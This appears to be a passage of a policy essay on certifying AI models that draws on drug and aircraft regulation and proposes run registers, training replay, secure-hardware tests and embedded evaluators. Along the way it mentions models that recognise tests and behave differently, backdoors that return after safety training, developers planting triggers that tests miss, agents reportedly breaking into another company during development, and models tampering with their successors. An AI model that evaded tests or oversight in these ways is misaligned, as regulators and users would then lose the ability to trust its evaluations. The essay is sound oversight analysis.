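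The FDA has accepted such records in place of the sterility test since 1985, under an arrangement called parametric release. According to *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010), which the FDA still lists as final, a manufacturer must identify the critical parameters, set validated limits for them, and describe how it loads the steriliser and what container holds the drug. The FDA has to approve the arrangement before the manufacturer uses it.

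The manufacturer still includes in every load a physical, chemical or biological indicator that shows whether the load received the heat treatment, and the FDA counts this as the laboratory test that the regulation requires. If a critical parameter such as temperature falls outside its limits, the manufacturer must reject the load, or reprocess it if its procedures allow, even if the load passes a sterility test. The arrangement covers only sterility, so the laboratory still tests each batch for strength and identity.

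### Retesting until a batch passes

A batch can fail a laboratory test because an analyst made a mistake or an instrument malfunctioned. Manufacturers therefore have a legitimate reason to test again, but they are also tempted to keep testing until the batch passes. FDA inspectors have found companies doing this and ignoring the failures, a practice that the agency's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) calls "testing into compliance."

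Under that guidance, the laboratory first looks for an error in its own work. If it finds a clear one, a retest can replace the original result, but the laboratory has to keep the original on record with an explanation. Otherwise the manufacturer investigates production as well, and any retesting follows a written procedure that sets the maximum number of retests in advance. The manufacturer can't change that maximum after seeing the results, and it has to report every result. It must investigate even if it rejects the batch, because the same fault may affect other batches.

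The FDA also restricts averaging. Suppose the limits are again 90 to 110 percent of the labelled dose. Results of 89, 90 and 91 average 90, which is within the limits, but the two retests tend to confirm the failing result of 89. Results of 80, 85 and 105 have the same average and suggest that something is wrong with the drug or the test. The FDA wants the manufacturer to judge the individual results in both cases. Adding up a model's failures over several attempts, as suggested for AI tests, is less open to this objection because a good result can't cancel a failure. A regulator would still learn something from seeing each attempt.

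A manufacturer may sometimes release a batch after an unexplained failure. In the FDA's example, a batch first tests at 89.5, seven retests give results between 98.8 and 99.1, and a full investigation finds nothing wrong in the laboratory or the factory. The manufacturer could reasonably conclude that the first result didn't reflect the quality of the batch.

In a 1993 court case before Judge Alfred Wolin, a central dispute between the US government and Barr Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs, was how many passing retests should outweigh a failure. Inspectors had repeatedly criticised Barr's testing, and the government wanted the court to order the company to suspend or recall many of its products.

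*United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, describes how Barr handled failed chemical tests. If the company could not explain a failure, two more analysts retested the sample. It released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits. Judge Wolin ruled that Barr could not rely on this procedure, because the amount of retesting needed depends on the history of the drug and the batch. He suggested that three passes out of four or five out of six would not be enough to overcome a failure, but that seven out of eight might be.

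The numbers support him. A batch exactly on the limit has an even chance of passing each test, so it would pass two retests one time in four and seven retests one time in 128. Seven passes don't establish how good the batch is, but requiring them makes it much less likely to pass by luck.

Wolin also disagreed with the government that a single unexplained failure always means a batch must be rejected. He called it "extreme" to reject a batch because one tablet in a million tested fell outside the limits. He decided that manufacturers can use scientific judgement, but that the point at which testing stops and the company decides whether to reject the batch must be fixed in advance.

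The ruling also says that a company using past batches to validate an existing process must include every batch made in the chosen period, unless it can document that a batch came from a different process or failed because of an operator's mistake. Wolin found five batches too few and advised companies to aim for 20 to 30. A failure rate of 10 percent would be unacceptable, so a company with one failure would need more than ten batches. A register of training runs would address the same two gaps, unreported runs and too few runs. According to the industry newsletter Pink Sheet, a later consent order required Barr, for two years, to tell the FDA about every failed test on the drugs it reintroduced, unless it could clearly document a laboratory error.

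### Three certificates for an aircraft

Aircraft makers produce fewer units than drug makers, and each aircraft is much more expensive. US aviation regulations divide an airliner's approval among three certificates.

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design. The manufacturer uses calculations, ground tests and flight tests to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the design meets the safety standards. For example, the structure has to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The approved design includes drawings, materials and the manufacturing processes that affect strength.

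A production certificate shows that the FAA has approved the manufacturer's system for controlling suppliers, inspecting parts and dealing with those that don't conform to the design. The system must include a flight test of each finished aircraft and a functional test of each engine.

An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft and certifies that it conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. An aircraft from a factory with a production certificate can get one without further proof, although the FAA may inspect it first. The certificate remains valid only if the owner maintains the aircraft.

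The manufacturer loads one wing to its limit and relies on evidence that the others match it. Where the failure of a single part would bring down the structure, the regulations require a design value for material strength that 99 percent of the material will exceed, with 95 percent confidence. Without assuming how strength varies, an engineer would need to test 299 samples and take the weakest as the limit, which is routine laboratory work with small pieces of metal. Showing with the same confidence that at most 1 percent of training runs are unsafe would also take 299 runs, all of them clean.

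### Why flight software depends on its development process

Aircraft software doesn't wear out and every copy is identical, so nobody has to test each copy for manufacturing faults, but the program itself can still contain an error. Regulators expect a fault that could destroy an airliner to have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. To show this by testing with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take some 340,000 years on one test system or more than three centuries on a thousand systems running together.

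Regulators therefore rely heavily on evidence about how developers wrote and checked the program. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept the industry standard DO-178C for this purpose. It sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. At the strictest level, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, have independent people check much of the work, and show through tests that each condition in every decision can affect the result by itself.

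Nobody has a formula that turns these objectives into a failure rate of one in a billion. Meeting them makes errors less likely, and experience with earlier software gives regulators some confidence that the method works. But meeting them mainly shows that the program does what its requirements specify. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the software worked as designed, but the design was dangerous because false readings from a single sensor could make it push the nose down.

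DO-178C controls the development process, but it also requires checks of the program itself. Reviewers can read the code, and the tests run on the version that will fly. If the developers change the program, they must analyse the effects and repeat the affected checks. Two teams that followed the standard perfectly would write different programs, and each program would need its own approval.

### What EASA asks about learning algorithms

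Reviewers cannot trace a requirement to individual weights in a trained model the way they can trace it to code. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. The paper gives guidance to early applicants and covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight.

The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, to show that the training data cover them, and to give evidence that the training process is reproducible. It also asks for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, which is how much the model changes when the training changes. Developers might test this by replacing some examples, adding noise or wrong labels, or starting from different random weights. This analysis is closely related to between-run variance.

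There is a standard way to make the idea exact. Let A(S) be the model that algorithm A produces from dataset S, and let S′ be the same dataset with one example replaced. The algorithm is stable to within s if, for every new example z,

|L(A(S), z) − L(A(S′), z)| ≤ s

where L is the loss. Developers can't check every possible z, so they have to estimate stability on some set of examples, and the choice matters. The 100 BERT copies that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned would look very stable on the ordinary test and very unstable on the sentences with subject and object swapped.

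EASA also requires developers to test the finished model on data kept separate from training, and to show that small changes in its input don't cause large changes in its output anywhere in the operating conditions. Evidence that the algorithm is stable therefore supplements these tests.

This approach suits a system that finds a runway in a camera image, because engineers can list the distances, weather and lighting in which it will operate. They can't make a comparable list for a general-purpose assistant, because its users can type anything. Many of the failures that matter come from people searching for requests that its developers didn't expect.

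### When process evidence is enough

Heat sterilisation is the clearest case of process records replacing a test of the product. Manufacturers understand the mechanism well enough to calculate the risk that a unit is not sterile from the temperature and time, which instruments measure in every load. They have also sterilised a very large number of loads, which gave them many chances to find errors in the calculation.

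Other cases meet only some of these conditions, and regulators ask for more evidence about each unit:

| Product | Understanding of the mechanism | What the maker measures | Units made | Check on each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-sterilised injections | A formula predicts the risk | Temperature and time | Very many loads | Indicator in every load |
| Tablets | Good | Ingredients, mixing, weight | Often hundreds of batches | Samples from every batch |
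| Aircraft structure | Good | Material strength, dimensions | Often hundreds or more | Inspection and a flight test |
| Flight software | Reviewers can read the code | Reviews and test results | One version, then exact copies | Approval of each new version |
| AI model from a new training run | Poor | Loss and test scores | Few | No agreed standard |

Regulators rely on process evidence for flight software partly because the necessary tests would take too long. A supporter of recipe certificates could argue that the same is true of AI, and cite the FDA's advice to control the process more tightly when the product cannot be measured well.

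That argument supports careful control of training, but it doesn't show that control is sufficient. A drug maker controls temperature because it knows what temperature does to microbes, but a developer who fixes every setting in a safety recipe doesn't have the same knowledge of how those settings affect a hidden trait. It also wouldn't have been obvious beforehand that answer length or the choice of optimizer needed controlling.

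### Training runs compared with batches and aircraft

Exact copies of a model's weights need no separate test, because a developer can check that each copy's cryptographic hash matches that of the tested file. This is a more reliable check of conformity than any inspection of an aircraft. In this respect, a released model resembles flight software. Products that use the same weights can still behave differently if their instructions, tools or safety classifiers differ.

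Each training run produces a new unit, even if the recipe is identical. An inspector can measure a new wing against the drawing and conclude that it will behave like the one in the load test, but nobody can do this with two sets of weights. The models from Chang and colleagues' same-seed reruns all followed one recipe, but a jailbreak test of one only roughly predicted how the others would do. In aviation terms, each run is closer to a new design than to another aircraft of an approved type.

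Safety training also has no equivalent of the formula for killing microbes, so developers can't predict how far doubling the training would reduce a trait. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the implanted backdoor sometimes came back as training continued.

A large developer may also pretrain only one base model for a product, whereas Wolin thought five batches were too few to validate an existing process. Continued process verification assumes that the process stays largely unchanged while data accumulate, but AI developers usually change the recipe before the next model. Some medical device makers also retrain their devices after approval, though usually for a much narrower task.

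Drug regulation has a provision for products that manufacturers rarely make. A company may sell a batch made to qualify its manufacturing process before qualification is complete if demand is very low, the drug decays quickly or patients face a shortage. The FDA expects this to be uncommon. Each batch still has to meet its release criteria, and the manufacturer has to watch closely for complaints and act on them. Large AI models would normally fall under this kind of exception.

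AI models are easier to test than vials in one way, because a sterility test destroys the vial, while a model can answer millions of prompts and remain unchanged. A developer who spends weeks of computing time on a model can run far more tests on it than a drug maker can run on one batch. Sample size is therefore a weaker reason to rely on process records for AI than for sterility, except for very rare failures. The harder problem is that some models recognise tests and behave differently in them, which microbes do not.

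Medicines and aircraft also have specifications agreed before testing. A sterile product must contain no living microbes, and a tablet's strength must fall within a set range. Laboratories that disagree can compare their methods with the published one. Clinical trials have already shown that a drug with those properties is acceptable for patients, so a batch only has to match that drug. No comparable specification exists for a safe disposition, so nobody could say which of the two conflicting tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol should decide a release.

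## Certificates that combine proof of the recipe with a test of the model

Regulators of medicines and aircraft want both evidence about the process and a check on each unit. A regulator of AI models could do the same with a certificate that combines proof of the recipe with an acceptance test of the finished model. The order of the steps matters because a developer or tester who acts too late can adjust their part to fit a result they have already seen.

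### The steps in order

1. The developer publishes fingerprints of the data, code, settings and any starting weights. The regulator publishes the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed, and the tester publishes a fingerprint of the hidden prompts. From then on, nobody can quietly change the recipe or the test to suit a result.
2. The developer opens an entry in a register of runs, and the verifier replies with a random value that determines the seed. This stops the developer from picking a seed or data order they have already tried.
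3. The developer trains the model, publishes each checkpoint's fingerprint as training produces it, and records how the run ended. An abandoned run leaves an entry too, so the verifier can count it.
4. The verifier replays randomly chosen segments of the run. A replay can expose undeclared data, changed settings or a different recipe.
5. The tester computes the fingerprint of the submitted weights, compares it with the last checkpoint in the register, and runs the acceptance test. The comparison catches a developer who has one model's history checked and hands over another model for testing. The test catches runs that went badly.
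6. The regulator issues a certificate for those exact weights.

Comparing the fingerprints in step 5 costs almost nothing, but without it the history and the test could concern two different models. The finished certificate might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Fingerprint of the weights |
| Recipe | Fingerprint of the recipe, with the record of the runs that validated it |
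| History | 100 of 1,000 segments replayed, all matching |
| Test | 300 unseen prompts, at most 3 failures allowed, 1 found |
| Attempts | Two registered runs: the first failed the test, the second passed at its only attempt |
| Coverage | The model alone, without tools or outside classifiers |
| Expiry | Six months, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

A customer who learned only that the model had passed would not know that half of the registered runs had failed. Even the full certificate doesn't protect against a trait that every run shares and the test misses, and it leaves out runs that the developer never registered.

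### When the recipe and the test disagree

When the replay succeeds but the model fails its test, a false alarm may be more likely than a bad run of a good recipe. For example, if the recipe gives an unsafe model in 5 percent of runs, and the test catches 80 percent of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones, then in 1,000 runs about 40 unsafe models and 95 safe ones would fail. Only about 30 percent of the rejected models would be unsafe.

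A developer whose model fails the first test will want another, and the regulator can write one into the rules beforehand. If safe models fail on 0.5 percent of prompts and unsafe ones on 2 percent, a follow-up with 3,000 new prompts that allows at most 35 failures would almost never pass an unsafe model or fail a safe one. Running the follow-up only when a model fails the first test saves most of the work of checking labels by hand.

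Failed tests are also evidence against the recipe. Two failures in a row are about three times as likely if 20 percent of the recipe's models are unsafe as if 5 percent are. That is a good reason to investigate before the next run, as a drug maker would after a failed batch.

A model may also pass the test when its replay fails. Replays occasionally fail even when the developer followed the recipe, so a second auditor should replay the same segment. If that replay also fails, the regulator should withhold the certificate, even if the test score is excellent. The evidence about the declared recipe no longer applies to this model, and the developer may have departed from the recipe to do something the test can't detect, such as plant a rare trigger.

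### What the recipe evidence adds

The acceptance test alone cut the unsafe share from 20 percent to 5.3 percent of the models that passed. Suppose evidence about the recipe has already lowered the share to 5 percent before the test. Of 1,000 models, 50 are unsafe and 10 of them pass, while 950 are safe and 855 of them pass. The unsafe share of the models that pass is now

10 / (10 + 855) = 1.2 percent

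| Evidence | Unsafe share of released models |
|---|---|
| None | 20 percent |
| Recipe evidence only | 5 percent |
| Test only | 5.3 percent |
| Both | 1.2 percent |
| Both, but the remaining unsafe models all behave well on the test | 5.5 percent |

Good evidence that the developer followed the recipe helps about as much here as a second test whose errors are unrelated to the first one's. But this depends on the recipe actually producing unsafe models only 5 percent of the time. If the true rate is 20 percent, then even when a developer follows the recipe perfectly, 5.3 percent of certified models are unsafe, more than four times what the regulator believes.

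Showing that the recipe works takes many training runs, and an inaccurate test means even more. To show that the unsafe share is below 20 percent using the 300-prompt test, a developer could train 100 models and accept the recipe if at most 16 fail. A recipe with a 20 percent unsafe share would pass about 4 percent of the time, and one with a 5 percent share about 81 percent of the time. With an error-free test, training 30 models and allowing at most two failures would work equally well. Running the 3,000-prompt test on every model would therefore save about 70 training runs. Few developers of large models could afford even 30 runs, so they would have to rely on evidence from small replicas or repeated post-training.

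The last row of the table shows a limit that more runs can't remove. If the developer validates the recipe with the same kind of test used on each finished model, both checks have the same blind spots. Recipe evidence adds most when it comes from investigations too slow or expensive to repeat for every model, such as months of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, a close study of the model's activations, or the record of earlier models in use. Investigating one run is informative about the next only for traits that the recipe produces reliably.

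### Change-control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves retraining procedures together with a test that each retrained model must pass. Some medical devices, such as software that examines scans, contain an AI model that the manufacturer wants to retrain as new data arrive. A manufacturer normally needs FDA authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each.

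FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. Some changes still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

In the December 2024 edition, the FDA explained that, for each change, the plan covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and deliver the update. The manufacturer keeps the test data separate from the training data, preferably taking them from different hospitals or clinics, and sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a retrained model doesn't meet the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and not release the change. It may test again if an investigation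 shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new authorization, and selling the altered device without one could lead to seizure or a court order.

The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with both the last one and the original. If each update only had to be within one point of the previous version's accuracy, the device could be ten points worse after ten updates and still have passed every comparison. Applying the same one-point limit to a comparison with the original would stop the decline at the second one-point drop.

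These plans leave out several steps of the combined scheme. The manufacturer chooses its own seeds and runs its own tests, and the FDA reviews the plan once instead of checking each update. The FDA expects manufacturers to train a small number of models and compare them on separate tuning data before the final test, but its guidance doesn't describe a public count of those models.

The FDA also recommends that a plan contain only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the device must keep its intended use. A plan like this could suit small, repeated updates to a general-purpose assistant, such as monthly training against new jailbreaks, but not a new generation of the assistant, whose abilities and uses nobody can list beforehand.

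### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

European rules let a company carry an assessment from one model to another. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the July 2025 code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the Commission's list of signatories. One chapter covers the most advanced models, whose risks could affect society as a whole.

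The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the English text, contains a provision on "similarly safe or safer models". It starts from a safe reference model, which must meet three conditions:

- The model was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
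- The company knows enough about the model, including its capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- The company has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Compared with the reference model, another model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if three conditions hold. The company must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general and risk-related ability, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The company must know of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially.

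A company can then skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires, as well as some of the regular updates to its risk report. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

This is sensible for risks that depend mainly on ability. A model that knows less chemistry than its predecessor is unlikely to be better at designing a chemical weapon. The provision is weaker for risks that depend on a model's tendencies, because the required benchmarks measure only abilities, and a company won't know of a difference in tendencies unless it looks for one. A company that measured only abilities might well have treated Chang and colleagues' three preference-optimization runs as equally safe, although their refusal rates differed by up to 6 points.

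The code requires a wide safety margin for uncertainty, such as measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. Variance between training runs would be a natural addition to these examples. Alternatively, the AI Office could require every new training run to pass an acceptance test for dispositions before a company uses the exemption. A reference model that qualifies only because it was already on sale in 2025 also seems a poor basis for an exemption, since it may never have had the full assessment.

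### Certificates between states

When the developer and the verifier are in different countries, the verifier may never see the weights, but it can still check much of the scheme:

| Part of the scheme | What a foreign verifier can check without the weights | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pass mark | That neither has changed since publication | A way to judge whether the recipe is any good |
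| Seed | That it came from the agreed random value | Nothing |
| Register | Dates, number of runs and reported results | An estimate of computing power, to detect private runs |
| Replay | Published fingerprints only | An isolated cluster that both sides trust, or a cryptographic proof |
| Test | The score | Proof that the answers came from the attested weights |

Secure hardware could supply the proof in the last row. Both governments first inspect the test program and agree on its fingerprint. The host country runs the program in the sealed area of a processor, where it loads the weights and computes their fingerprint. The foreign verifier sends encrypted prompts that only the program can decrypt. The program collects the model's answers, passes them to a judge model in the same sealed area, and outputs the number of failures. The chip signs a statement containing that number and the two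 fingerprints, and the verifier compares the fingerprints with the register.

Releasing only the number keeps the weights in their home country and stops either side from collecting dangerous answers. It also makes errors by the judge harder to find. The governments could agree to inspect a small random sample of answers in a room with staff from both sides, then retire those prompts.

The governments could guard against a compromised chip by running the test on processors from two manufacturers and comparing the results. The EU code calls for companies to use attested secure hardware, where appropriate, to protect unreleased weights in use, so some of this equipment may already be in place.

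A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chips. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' system, an auditor can choose any calculation on the hidden data and weights. The developer runs it and publishes the answer, with a proof that the calculation used the same weights as the attested training run. The auditor can check each proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training step on one image took 47 to 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision.

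They demonstrated the system on image classifiers and small recommendation models, where the cheapest audits cost about $108 and $10 respectively. The system reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against tampered training data. Liang and colleagues' proofs of test scores work for much larger language models but don't include a proof of training.

The two governments also have to decide who holds the secret prompts. If the host government holds them, its developers could train on them. If the foreign government holds them, it could write an unfair test or claim failures that never happened. Both problems would be smaller if each government wrote half of the prompts, published a fingerprint of its half before training started, and revealed the prompts after the result. Comparing the model's scores on the two halves would help show whether the host had leaked its half.

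The test prompts need to stay secret only until the developer has committed to the finished weights, because nobody can train the committed weights any further. The developer could still train its next model on those prompts, so every test needs new ones. Some prompts could never be published, since a good question about a nerve agent may reveal what the government that wrote it knows.

Companies and evaluators already face a small version of this problem. The EU code bars a company from storing or analysing the inputs or outputs of an outside evaluator's tests without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute.

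A certificate between states covers only the models they present. A government could have a civilian model certified and run a different one for its military, and no test of the certified model would reveal the other.

### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

No regulator issues such certificates yet, but some companies have begun to admit outsiders who could do part of the work. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, leading US developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the arrangement is voluntary and companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, investigate and publish.

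In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it is doing this because it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some information is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Evaluators can see more of the evidence and publish their conclusions.

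NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Evaluators at the lowest of three levels of access, such as SecureBio, investigate narrow subjects and need approval to publish.

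This access could help with the hardest entry on a certificate, the number of attempts, because evaluators inside a company are more likely to hear about abandoned runs and failed tests. It would not support a complete recipe claim, because METR can't access the model's architecture, which a verifier needs to replay a training run.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

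Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine, because the companies choose them and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A regulator could remove much of the conflict of interest by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a fund that all developers pay into.

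Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to make outside testing compulsory. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that his proposal covers cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could increase those risks. It would let a government agency block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He cites the FAA as an example to follow, though the FAA also certifies an aircraft's design and the factory that builds it.

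### Certifying outcomes or process

Many people would prefer a certificate that covers only the finished model. A model helps or harms people through its behaviour, and a regulator who judges only behaviour leaves developers free to find better training methods. If a certificate depended on a validated recipe, a developer might keep using that recipe instead of a safer one to avoid repeating the validation. Recipe checks also expose commercial secrets, and developers change their recipes so often that a validation may be out of date before it is finished. Testing is cheap compared with training a large model, and testers can repeat it as often as they like.

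Supporters of process evidence reply that a test of the finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that final testing could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during development. A model can cause damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model, and some models recognise when they are being tested.

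Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but its timing argument is sound, since an acceptance test before release can't undo something a model did in training. However, the argument supports watching how a company develops its models, and a proof that the developer followed a recipe provides only part of that oversight. The replay would have matched for an agent that attacked another company during training, as long as the attack happened in the declared training environment.

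Nobody has shown a safety recipe to be reliable for a large model, which is the strongest objection to relying on process. In the table of evidence, recipe evidence alone and the test alone do about equally well, but the test's figure is easier to check. A tester can estimate how often a test catches unsafe models by trying it on models with known faults, while checking the 5 percent figure for the recipe takes dozens of expensive runs. A regulator who could have only one kind of evidence about a large model should therefore choose the test for now.

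Process evidence is useful even when the recipe has not been validated. The register shows how many models the developer rejected, and the replay can expose planted data or training on the test. The regulator can ask for both without prescribing a method. A developer could then change its recipe, as long as it declared the change before training and accepted that the old validation no longer counted.

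### Expiry and recertification

A certificate for exact weights ends as soon as the weights change. Other changes leave the model's history intact but make the test out of date:

| Change | What should happen to the certificate |
|---|---|
| Exact copy on another machine | It stays valid once the fingerprint matches |
| Fine-tuning, merging with another model, or rounding the weights to save memory | It ends. The new weights need a test and a record of how the developer made them |
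| New tools, new standing instructions, or more computing time per answer | The history stands, but the tester repeats the test under the new conditions |
| Weaker or missing safety classifiers | The same, if the certificate covered the whole product |
| New run of the same recipe | The new model needs its own certificate, but the recipe's validation carries over |
| Changed recipe | The new model needs its own certificate, and the validation starts again |
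| Leaked test prompts or a new kind of attack | The regulator suspends it until the model passes a new test |

Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so any fine-tuning should end a certificate. This could burden developers who update a model every week. A plan like the FDA's would help. The regulator would approve the update method and pass mark once, and the developer would test every update against them. Companies that fine-tune models for customers could run an automatic test on each result. If a developer publishes the weights, the certificate covers only the original model, since anyone can download a copy and change it.

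The EU code has similar triggers for updating a risk report, including further post-training, new tools, more computing power per answer, serious incidents, and improvements in testing that cast doubt on the earlier assessment. A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities, tendencies and circumstances are unchanged.

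An unchanged model should still be retested after a set period, because attackers learn more about it and its old test gets easier to study. Six months would match the EU's reporting cycle, and shorter periods may suit models that many people are trying to attack.

If investigators discover a hidden trait in a certified model and trace it to the recipe, every model from that recipe may have it. The regulator should then suspend the certificates of all those models until someone has checked each one for the trait. Under the EU code, a company has six months to act when a reference model loses its status, which is a long time to leave the other models in use if the trait is dangerous.
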